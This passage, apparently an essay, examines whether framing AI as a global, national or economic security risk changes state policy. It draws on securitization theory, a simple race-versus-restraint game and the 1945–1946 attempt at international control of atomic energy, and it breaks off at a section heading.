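# Does declaring AI a global security risk change policy?

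## Three ways to frame the danger from AI, and what counts as a policy outcome

Governments, scientists and companies disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and what kind of danger it poses. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and called reducing it a global priority. The signatories wanted to protect humanity from AI. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. The commission was also concerned with security, but it wanted to protect the United States from China. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a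 study of the language American institutions use about AI, discusses both statements. Other official texts describe AI as an industry like any other, without mentioning humanity or an enemy.

It is an open question whether the choice between these descriptions changes what governments do. Much of the evidence comes from older dangers such as nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and epidemics, because the record on AI is short. That record consists largely of declarations, which are public statements by a body with standing (a government, a summit, the UN Security Council, a group of recognized experts) that a problem is a security matter.

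### One danger in three frames

Framing a problem means describing it in a way that implies who is in danger, from what, and what kind of remedy fits. E-International Relations' student introduction, *Securitisation Theory*, offers three questions to ask about any security claim: security for whom, from what, and by whom?

The global security frame treats AI as a danger to all of humanity that states must address together. The national security frame treats it as a danger to one state, or as a means for a rival to overtake that state. The economic frame treats it as a matter of growth, jobs, competitiveness and consumer protection, to be handled through ordinary legislation.

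The idea of "global security" is older than the worry about AI. In *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022), Martin argued that climate change deserves the security label because the label gives a problem priority for money and effort. But Martin wanted that security to cover all of humanity rather than the state. Project Syndicate's *Redefining National Security for the Post-Pandemic World* made a similar proposal, arguing that three decades of attempts to broaden "national security" had largely failed.

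The same danger can be described in each frame. For example, someone with malicious intent and little training wants to make a biological weapon, and an AI model supplies the expert advice they lack.

A government that adopts the global security frame sees a threat to humanity, because engineered epidemics and software both cross borders. The remedy is an international agreement, so the foreign ministry takes the lead. The agreement might set common safeguards for powerful models and common rules for companies that synthesize DNA to order, so that an attacker cannot turn to the country with the weakest rules. Diplomats take the proposal to the United Nations, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons) or an international summit on AI.

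In the national security frame, the same model endangers the country's own population and armed forces, and the threat comes from a specific attacker, usually a terrorist group or a hostile state. Defence, interior and intelligence officials take charge. In the United States, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note, concern about AI has drawn in the Department of Homeland Security and its office for countering weapons of mass destruction. Such officials will want secret tests of what the models can do, and they will want to keep foreign spies from copying the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. They meet in a national security council or with allies, and much of what they discuss stays classified.

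An economics ministry would treat the model as a product with a dangerous defect. The defect threatens the public, as consumers, and biotechnology firms, which would lose business if customers stopped trusting the technology. The remedies are product-safety rules, liability and insurance, and legislators weigh each safeguard against the drug research it might slow down. The debate takes place mostly in public, in parliamentary committees, standards bodies and eventually the courts.

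Any of the three frames could lead to a duty to screen orders for dangerous DNA sequences, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a state which imposed one purely for its own protection would make other states safer too. So the wording of a rule is poor evidence of the frame behind it. The frame probably has more influence on which officials are responsible for the issue and which drawbacks they consider acceptable.

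### How a problem becomes a security matter

The standard account, known as the Copenhagen School, comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). It holds that no problem is a security problem by nature. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates this with road deaths, which far outnumber deaths from terrorism. Societies tolerate traffic accidents, yet since September 2001 governments have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war.

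Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, meaning steps that the normal rules of politics would not allow. A speaker, normally someone with authority such as a minister, declares a threat to the existence of something, called the referent object, and asks for exceptional measures to protect it. The referent object is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or an animal species. An audience then has to agree. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later formulation by Buzan and Wæver, in which a political community comes "to treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object".

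The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that some utterances do things as well as describe them. A person who says "I do" at a wedding thereby marries. A declaration of danger, unlike a wedding vow, can fail, so the Copenhagen School distinguishes a securitizing move, which is the attempt, from securitization, which requires the audience to accept it. For example, an interior minister would make a securitizing move by telling parliament that chatbots could arm terrorists and asking for the power to shut down any AI company overnight. If parliament grants the power, it has securitized AI. If the members are unconvinced and send the matter to a committee, AI remains an ordinary political issue, open to debate and compromise.

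Securitization can succeed even when the danger isn't real, because it only requires persuading an audience. The theory's founders distrusted the process for that reason, and because emergency powers tend to escape legal control. They generally preferred to move issues back into normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking reports that some of their critics consider certain dangers, above all climate change, grave enough to deserve emergency treatment.

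The theory dealt mainly with states and similar groups. Buzan and Wæver returned to scale in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), which discusses macrosecuritization, or securitization in which the referent object is larger than a state. That object may be a civilization or a bloc, but for AI the relevant one is humanity. A danger on this scale can combine many national fears into one, as the Cold War did. The Copenhagen School had argued that most securitization would stay at the level of states, because states easily cast each other as threats, while a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

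Dalaqua's analysis of the movement against nuclear weapons after the Cold War gives an example. The speakers are activists, the referent object is humankind, the threat is the existence of the weapons, and the measure is a treaty to abolish them. The difficulty is the fifth part, the audience, because the governments that own the weapons are the ones whose agreement would count.

There is no world government to accept a claim made on humanity's behalf, so in practice the strongest states have to accept it. They must reach a great-power consensus, which means agreeing that the danger is shared and matters more than their rivalry. The political scientist Nathan Sears later blamed the absence of that consensus for most failures of macrosecuritization. His earlier article *Existential security* (2020) proposed humankind as the referent object for security policy and warned that the national security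 frame could make threats to human survival worse.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a reply to Sears, doubt that framing a danger as a threat to "humanity" is harmless. The word covers people who differ greatly in how exposed they are to a danger and how much they did to create it, and a powerful state can pass off its own interests as everyone's. This could also happen with AI. If the countries that own the most capable models agreed to stop anyone else from building them, they could truthfully say that they had reduced the risk of an engineered epidemic, but they would also have locked in their own lead.

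### Threat language and risk language

Speakers also differ in how they describe the danger, whoever it affects. Threat language identifies a direct source of harm, usually an enemy, and justifies emergency measures. Risk language describes conditions under which harm could arise, and calls for precaution and routine management. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry named the second approach "riskification" because he thought the Copenhagen theory had no good place for it.

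In a scheme that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt from earlier work on security, threat language justifies secrecy and unconstrained executive action in the name of survival. Risk language justifies safety margins and efforts to make whatever is being protected more resilient. Normal politics trades safety off against other goods. For the biological weapon, threat language leads towards intelligence operations against a named group, while risk language leads towards regular testing of every new model, regardless of who might misuse it.

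Either risk or threat language can go with either security frame. *The Securitisation of Climate Change*, a comparison of Germany, Mexico, Turkey and the United States, combines three referent objects (territory, individuals, the planet) with the two languages, giving six combinations. A declaration about all humanity can therefore make quite mild requests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, as global risk language because they speak of catastrophe but recommend research and prudent governance. They class the Center for AI Safety's sentence as global threat language, which seems debatable because it contains the word "risk", names no enemy and proposes no measure. The classification therefore rests on the sentence's mention of extinction and its comparison with nuclear war.

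Alarming language does not reliably produce strong measures. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, a study of climate politics, found that talk of crisis and even apocalypse rarely led to anything exceptional and mostly accompanied piecemeal technical fixes. Calling a danger a risk is also not always milder than calling it a threat. Hobson and Corry warn that threats are specific, whereas the conditions for possible harm are everywhere, so a government that tries to secure people against all of them has no obvious point at which to stop.

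### What a declaration can do in law

Most declarations have no legal force. At the international level, the exception is a finding by the UN Security Council, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that a situation is a threat to the peace. The finding alone obliges nobody to act, but it allows the Council to impose sanctions and other measures short of force under Article 41, or to take military action under Article 42. Article 25 commits every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions. In 2004, for example, the Council's Resolution 1540 declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and required all states to pass laws to keep such weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

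Martin stresses that this gives the Council wide discretion. It can dictate coordinated action and override other treaty obligations, and its resolutions on terrorism and drug trafficking show that it can act without sanctions or military force. But it needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A Council debate or a statement by its president does not trigger these powers.

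A UN General Assembly resolution on a danger of this kind is a recommendation, however large the majority. A summit communiqué records political promises that no court will enforce, and an expert statement has no legal standing. Any of them may start a negotiation that ends in a treaty, but only the treaty is binding, and only on the states that join it.

Declarations can work quite differently within a country. Several legal scholars whom Martin cites want governments to classify climate change as a national emergency because that would give the executive wide powers. A president's declaration about one country's security may therefore have more immediate legal effect than a declaration by nearly every government about global security.

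### Four levels of outcome, and the counterfactual

"Policy change" can mean anything from a speech to the destruction of an arsenal, so it helps to separate four levels of effect.

Attention is the easiest outcome to achieve. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. Bareis and Ackerl cite her to support their claim that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already "materializing in policy decisions", but the speech alone shows only that she had come across the sentence.

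The next level is institutions and money, where a government creates a body or pays for work that would not otherwise happen. Britain, for example, set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Binding rules create legal duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

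Changed conduct means that states or companies stop doing something dangerous or start doing something protective. The United States, for example, gave up its biological weapons programme and destroyed the stocks. Conduct can change before any rule exists, as it did in that case. Conduct is the level that matters for safety, and the other three don't guarantee it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of it.

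That sequence makes it hard to credit a declaration with a result, because declarations often follow agreement instead of causing it. The preamble of the Biological Weapons Convention speaks of acting for the sake of all mankind, which is the global security frame in its purest form. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that states first dismantled their programmes for national security reasons and only then negotiated the treaty; the American aim was to keep such weapons from spreading to adversaries. Someone who started from the preamble would credit the frame with a decision that states had already made for other reasons. There is even more reason to suspect that agreement comes before a Security Council finding, because any permanent member can veto one.

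Each case therefore has to be judged against what would probably have happened without the declaration. Nobody can observe that, but there is indirect evidence in the interests of the states concerned, records of what persuaded the decision-makers, and comparisons with similar problems that nobody declared a security matter. Dates also help, because a declaration explains little about a measure that officials had already drafted. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that reporting duties like those in Biden's order are standard for medicines and aircraft, which suggests that ordinary politics could have produced them for AI too. They think that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. If they are right, modest measures are weak evidence of a frame's power, and the better evidence comes from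 cases in which states accepted a restraint that their own interests and ordinary politics would not have produced.

A declaration can also matter when states would have adopted some rule anyway. It may bring the rule forward by some years or determine which of several possible rules they adopt. If the danger grows quickly, adopting a rule a few years earlier could provide most of the benefit.

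## Why the choice of frame could change what states do

Governments mostly act on what they expect to gain and lose, so a frame will change relations between rivals only if it changes those expectations. A simple game between two states shows which expectations matter and how much they would have to change for the states to act differently. The payoffs are invented, not based on real-world data.

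### Two states, restraint or a race

Two rival states each decide whether to race for a powerful technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, they spend heavily, neither gets ahead, and each gets 1.

Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would still race to get 4.

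Now suppose that racing is itself dangerous, so that each state loses c if one or both of them race. This loss might represent the expected damage from an engineered epidemic or from an AI system that nobody can control. A state that races alone now gets 4 − c and its rival gets −c. If both race, each gets 1 − c.

If c is greater than 1, a state whose rival shows restraint does better by showing restraint too, because 4 − c is less than 3. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice, because the damage will happen anyway and a state that holds back also falls behind. The dilemma therefore becomes an assurance game, in which each state prefers restraint if and only if it expects the other to show restraint.

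How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on c. Let q be the probability it assigns to that. If the state restrains itself, it expects 3q − c(1 − q). If it races, it expects q(4 − c) + (1 − q)(1 − c), which simplifies to 3q + 1 − c. Restraint is therefore better when q is greater than 1/c. At c = 2, the state has to think its rival more likely than not to hold back, while at c = 10 any probability above one in ten is enough.

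A bigger prize for racing alone has the opposite effect. If the prize rises from 4 to 5 while the shared loss c stays at 2, a lone racer ends up with 3, the same as under mutual restraint. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back then has no reason to hold back too, and racing is still the better response if the rival races. The shared loss would have to rise to 3 to bring the required confidence back to one half.

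| | No shared loss | c = 2 | c = 2, prize raised to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for its rival | 2 for the racer, −2 for its rival | 3 for the racer, −2 for its rival |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each | −1 each |
| Confidence needed for restraint | no level suffices | above one half | no level suffices |

A frame therefore matters only if it changes how governments perceive c, q or the prize. The global security frame draws attention to the shared loss, while a national security frame built around a rival draws attention to the prize and gives governments reasons to distrust the other side. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) uses the second frame, describing AI as a contest between the free world and China, and its critics responded by stressing the shared loss. The economic frame tends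 to leave out catastrophe and define the prize as growth and market share.

The change also has to happen in both states. Suppose one government comes to believe that c is 2 while its rival still puts it at 0.5. The sceptical government will race, and the worried one, if it knows this, will race as well. Persuading one government therefore won't prevent a race unless the other is persuaded too and each knows that the other is. *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of nuclear weapons, describes Truman as only half persuaded of the case for international control of atomic energy, and Stalin as apparently never having considered it.

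The same article suggests why c can look small to decision-makers. Many believe that nuclear deterrence makes major wars rarer, but far more destructive if it fails. Today's citizens and leaders get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. In the game, if the whole loss is 10 but a government counts only a tenth of it as its own, it acts as though c were 1 and no longer prefers restraint. Choosing humanity as the referent object is a way of asking that government to count the whole loss.

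### Sears's theory of great-power consensus

Agreement between rivals is central to Sears's theory of why states rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity. He set out the theory in a dissertation he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to a tribute by Lecavalier (2023).

The theory holds that two accounts of the danger compete inside each great power. In one, humanity is under threat and needs common measures to protect it, while in the other, the nation is under threat, usually from another great power, and needs strength. The great powers can reach a consensus if the humanity account prevails among them. But if the national account prevails, each fears its rivals more than the danger they share, and macrosecuritization fails.

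Sears named three variables that affect the outcome of the contest. The first is the stability of the distribution of power. When the ranking of states is shifting, a new technology may determine which state becomes the strongest, and so the prize in the game is larger. The second is domestic actors. Scientists, generals and companies have different interests and different degrees of influence over the officials who must be convinced. The third is leaders' beliefs about how serious a threat is and where it comes from, which directly affect c and q.

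He examined the attempt to place atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and AI from 2014 onwards. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) summarizes the wider puzzle as why the great powers had agreed to treat some dangers as existential and not others. Sears put nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the successes, and atomic control, climate change, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI and biodiversity loss among the failures.

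Some of the successes on the list may not belong there. Belfield doubts whether the biological weapons ban should count, because the Soviet Union cheated on it, and proposes the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of great-power consensus. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, go further and argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. They also offer a different explanation. In their account, policy makers who accept that humanity is in mortal danger must also accept that its time may be limited, but they tend to treat such dangers as permanent.

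A more serious difficulty is that great-power consensus is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. If the strongest states agree that a danger matters more than their rivalry, they have already done most of what macrosecuritization requires. The explanation therefore depends on the three variables, and three cases are too few to separate their effects. Another problem is that language is unlikely to stabilize the distribution of power, even if a speech can change what a leader believes and perhaps whose advice the leader listens to. Where that distribution decides the matter, the account of the danger that prevails mostly reflects it and has little effect of its own.

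Belfield recalls that Sears, in an earlier article, concluded that only the United States, Russia and China had the material capacity to destroy humanity. On that view, a consensus needs very few members, which makes it easier to imagine but also easier for a single government to block. Most of the public declarations on AI came after Sears died in March 2023, so they are a fairer test of his theory than the cases he used to build it.

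### Who takes charge, and what they can justify at home

Frames can also affect policy within a single government by influencing which agency handles an issue. Officials bring their agency's habits to a new problem. Defence ministry staff study rivals' capabilities and plan for the worst about their intentions, so their advice will tend to lower q. Safety regulators study accidents, so their advice will tend to raise c. The head of government may then choose rationally, but from options that depend on which agency prepared the briefing.

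The official texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed differ as this would predict. They coded passages by theme and compared each theme's share of each document. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, military themes made up 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, military themes made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. These figures don't show that either document led to a decision that the other would have prevented.

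A frame also affects which measures a government can defend at home. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that securitization widens the range of policies the public will accept, and they cite two early forecasts. Allen and Chan expected in 2017 that governments would consider measures as drastic as those of the first nuclear decades. Leung predicted in 2019 that security concerns would bring export controls. The United States did later restrict sales of advanced chips to China, explicitly to protect its lead in AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the controls have affected cooperation between the two countries.

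Leaders also have to justify restraint at home. A president who agrees to delay a powerful system gives up something that voters, generals and investors may want. The president can present the delay as protection if the public sees AI as a common danger, but if the public sees AI as a contest, the delay looks like a concession to the enemy, and opponents will say so. A leader who privately considers the danger grave might still race because the prevailing frame makes restraint too hard to defend.

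### When one state's security protects others

National security and global security don't always conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells borrow Buzan and Wæver's distinction between positive and negative linkage. Linkage is positive when a measure a state takes for its own security also protects other states. It is negative when states see each other as the threat, so that one state's protection makes the others less safe.

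A national limit on what AI models can do in biology is an example of positive linkage. It is worth having whatever rivals do, so a government can act without trusting them. States also share an interest in remaining the only actors capable of large-scale violence, so even hostile governments have the same reason to keep dangerous capabilities away from private groups. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore see national action as a possible first step. One state can act more easily than a group of states can launch a multilateral initiative, and governments can later negotiate over whatever they couldn't solve alone, as they did with biological weapons.

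Negative linkage pushes states towards the race outcome in the game. If AI promises a military advantage, a state that treats it as a national security matter will probably build it into its armed forces. Rivals respond by spending more and testing less. In the worst case Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe, a state sees that its rival is close to a transformative system and bombs the rival's data centres to stop it.

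Some measures serve both national advantage and global security. The US government might force AI companies to guard the weights of their best models so that China cannot copy them. This would also make the models harder for terrorists to steal, which protects everyone. But secure weights would also make an American lead last longer, so the US would have more to gain from racing alone.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that what a government says it is protecting matters less than how it describes the threat and what it does about it. That finding complicates a simple preference for the global frame. A government can care only about its own citizens and still see AI itself as the danger, since cyberattacks, engineered epidemics and uncontrollable systems would harm them along with everyone else. Lewis-Jones (2025) makes a similar point about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure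 to establish existential security*, arguing that a failure to protect humanity would also defeat the central purpose of national security, which is survival. The national frame is damaging when a government sees its rival as the danger and AI as the means of winning.

Positive linkage is limited to measures that benefit a state even if it acts alone, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But a state that slows down its own most capable systems alone may fall behind its rivals. A self-interested state will therefore slow down only if it expects them to do the same, and the national frame gives it little reason to expect that.

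### Cheap talk and reversed causes

Sceptics can reply that states give up nothing by making declarations and will act on their interests anyway. The game partly supports this. At c = 2, a state that intends to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and −1 if its rival races too. It therefore wants its rival to believe it will hold back, and it will happily sign any declaration that requires nothing of it. The rival can work this out, so a signature alone should hardly change q.

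Rivals have also cooperated on dangerous technology out of self-interest, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In the early 1960s, they report, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. American officials wanted fewer accidental wars, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets. The Open Skies Treaty reduced the risk of miscalculation by letting its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. American and Chinese authorities have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrencies.

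But interests depend on beliefs about what will happen. Nobody has an interest in avoiding an epidemic that they think is impossible. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, explains cooperation by states' calculations of gain, but even he accepts that ideas and habits of thought help form the interests from which they calculate. A declaration that brings new evidence of danger may change c, and a rival's scientists can check that evidence, whereas they cannot check a promise. A declaration can also commit a government to measures, such as inspections, that it would refuse if it were secretly racing. During the Cold War the superpowers worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons, and Bucknall and colleagues credit that work with helping to advance arms control. The cheap-talk objection is strong against statements that demand nothing, but much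 weaker when they come with access or money.

Cooperation can also increase the advantage that states compete for. Bucknall and colleagues warn that some safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), also make models more useful. Joint tests for weapons knowledge could reveal military secrets, and a partner could hide a back door in shared software. A leading state may fear most that its rival will learn more than it does. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and shared protocols the most suitable research areas for cooperation between rivals. Because of these risks, a government could accept the global frame completely and still refuse most joint projects.

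The causation may also run backwards, with the institution determining the frame. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves attribute the contrast between the commission's report and Biden's order to the mandates of the bodies that wrote them. Legislators who wanted a military view of AI created a commission on national security, and the commission supplied one. Securitization theory offers no clear way to tell which came first. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, the theory describes a process and falls well short of a fully specified causal theory.

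A state's interests may shape how it frames AI, and that frame may in turn shape its policy. For example, a government that already worries about a rival gives a new technology to its defence ministry, which then describes the technology in terms of rivalry and asks for more money. The frame came from earlier interests, but it now keeps the issue with the defence ministry. Separating the two effects would require cases in which the frame changed before the interests or the responsible agency did, or in which similar states with similar interests adopted different frames.

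### Uncertainty and unequal capacities

Rabitz's own theory poses a harder problem, because it predicts weak early cooperation on any new technology, however it is framed. He gives two causes. The first is uncertainty about how the technology works, what harm it could do and whether it will be profitable, which leads governments to estimate its costs and benefits differently. The second is that technological capacity is unequally distributed. States that own a technology tend to see its benefits and resist controls, while states that lack it see mainly the dangers or ask for a share. For example, nuclear-armed states usually oppose disarmament initiatives, and states with strong cyberwarfare units are less keen on international controls than states without such units.

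Both obstacles shrink as knowledge accumulates and the technology spreads. By then, however, industries, laws and research institutions have grown up around the technology, making change difficult. Rabitz calls this sociotechnical lock-in. States can now agree on binding rules, but they mostly harden existing ones. States therefore tend to regulate too weakly at first and too conservatively later.

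Synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, illustrates the early stage. A few industrialized countries and China dominate the research. Poorer countries want access to the technology or protection from its risks, while the United States has resisted rules that would burden its companies. The international response so far has been mostly non-binding guidelines and decisions.

Nuclear power illustrates the later stage. Within a year of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states adopted treaties on notifying each other of accidents and on helping the victims, but neither treaty did much to prevent accidents. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 turned existing technical guidance into law without changing much of its content. Rabitz argues that states would have created stronger oversight without lock-in. However, he chose the two cases to illustrate his theory, and nobody can observe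 the nuclear regime that would have emerged otherwise.

He applies the theory to AI only briefly, pointing to deep uncertainty and to the concentration of research in a few places. In the game, this means that governments disagree about c and face different prizes. If the leading state can win 5 by racing alone and its rival only 4, then at c = 2 the leader will race, and the rival has no reason to hold back either. Convincing the rival of the danger will not stop the race as long as the leader's prize is so large.

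Governments can have reason for restraint even when the harm is uncertain. If a government sees a one-in-five chance of a loss of 10 and otherwise no loss, its expected loss is 2, the same as a certain loss of 2. A frame that makes governments take an unlikely catastrophe seriously could therefore matter most while the evidence is still poor. Such a frame fails when two governments put very different odds on the same catastrophe. Rabitz also allows that cooperation can bring joint gains where all the relevant states expect the harm to exceed the benefit, and that states with opposed interests can trade concessions on unrelated matters.

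Lock-in also makes early wording matter more than the theory first suggests. Rabitz finds that states' early non-binding rules constrain the binding ones that follow. If a frame shapes what a non-binding declaration on AI covers and whom it leaves out, those choices may survive in a treaty decades later. The effect would be slow and easy to miss, because the declaration would look like a failure for years. Lock-in could also do harm if the early commitments were too weak.

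### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry worry that the global security frame might work and that the strong would benefit. Their concern and the cheap-talk objection can't both be entirely right, because a frame that changes nothing can't extend anyone's power.

Hobson and Corry doubt Sears's assumption that the logic of security stays the same whether it protects a state or the species. The idea of national security took shape in the United States around 1940, and Wæver modelled his theory on the politics that followed, with its secrecy, emergency powers and division between "us" and "them". Applying that logic to the whole planet may bring the same practices with it. Hobson and Corry point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, in which the fear that someone could easily cause mass destruction leads to surveillance of everyone.

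The frame also requires somebody to decide what counts as a danger to humanity and what humanity must do about it. Powerful states and their experts would probably make those decisions. Hobson and Corry note that liberal states have often justified war and intervention as protecting human life, and they expect "existential security" to reproduce existing hierarchies in a similar way. People who live under the resulting measures would have no global parliament in which to oppose them.

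Hobson and Corry are warning about how states might use the frame, and they offer no case in which a declaration about AI or another existential danger had this effect. They also credit Sears with forcing the question of what security should mean when disasters cross every border. But the suspicion they raise can affect whether cooperation succeeds, as well as whether it is fair. If the leading AI power announces that humanity's safety requires a halt to new development, its rivals may suspect it of trying to preserve its lead. That suspicion would lower q even if the announcement were sincere.

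Sears raised a similar doubt about his own work in a conversation with Belfield in September 2020. He asked who defines "humanity" and for what ends, and admitted that he had glossed over differences between communities to create that concept. He thought that calling existential risk a global priority required a global discussion. For AI, the first question about any proposed restraint is whether it binds the states that own the most capable models as tightly as those that have none.

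## International control of atomic energy, 1945–1946

Soviet diplomats raised much the same question about the atomic bomb in 1946, when only the United States had one. Both governments said publicly that the weapon endangered everyone, and each proposed a treaty to get rid of it. By the end of the year the talks had failed and both countries were continuing their bomb programmes.

### Warnings before and after Hiroshima

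Physicists described the bomb as a common danger before anyone had built one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and to open talks on international control, meaning regulation of atomic weapons and the science behind them by treaty or an international body. Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what this episode can teach about AI, he mainly left the impression that he might be a security risk.

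In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that the American and British lead on the atomic bomb would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought that only international agreements could protect the country from the larger bombs an arms race would bring.

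The Franck Report followed in June 1945, written by seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck. The report argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy or by buying up the world's uranium, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. It also appealed to national interest, pointing out that a country with its people and industry crowded into large cities would be especially vulnerable in an atomic war. A panel of four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report. Officials had kept the report secret, so it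 reached only a handful of people, who had mostly made up their minds.

After Hiroshima, the warning reached a worldwide audience. On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, declared that the only complete protection for the civilized world was to prevent war. They admitted that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a determined aggressor, and they asked the United Nations to set up a commission. In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joined his American and British counterparts in making the same request.

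The UN General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946. It asked the commission for proposals on sharing basic science, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic bombs from national arsenals, and inspecting states to detect violations. Less than six months after Hiroshima, every great power had formally agreed to treat atomic energy as a global security problem, and there was an institution to address it.

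Some of that support was shallow. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, came to favor cooperation after he found that the bomb gave him no leverage over the Soviets. He then set up a committee on international control, partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic policy. Other officials expected the talks to fail and wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame.

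### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch and Gromyko

Byrnes's committee, under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, published its plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, in March 1946. Oppenheimer and the other consultants who drafted it thought inspection alone would fail, because a factory making fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could serve a weapons programme. States could still do research and generate power under licence. Since no government could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding one doing so would prove a violation.

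In case the agreement collapsed, the consultants also proposed spreading the Authority's plants among several countries, so that no state would have a commanding lead if governments seized what was on their soil. A weaker part of the plan was its reliance on "denaturing", a treatment that was supposed to make reactor fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists soon pointed out that this might not work, and they turned out to be right. The report also left open whether the United Nations would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them.

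Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch declined to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote it. On 14 June he told the new commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Throughout the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he spoke on behalf of the world's peoples and presented their choice as world peace or world destruction. In London, The Spectator (1946) said there had been room for just one more great speech on the subject, and called for a factual study of atomic power instead of more such speeches.

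Baruch kept the Authority but reduced its role in mining and refining, which he wanted to leave largely to private companies. His most disputed addition was a proposal for swift and certain penalties against any state that broke the rules, with no right for permanent members of the Security Council to veto them. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

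Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. He called any violation a crime against humanity but left the penalties to each country's own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would oversee the exchange of information and compliance with the treaty, and the veto would apply to everything they did.

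The veto dominated the public argument, although it probably mattered little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, and a veto at the United Nations could not stop them. But Baruch had emphasized the issue so much that he could not easily compromise.

### Why each side wanted the other to go first

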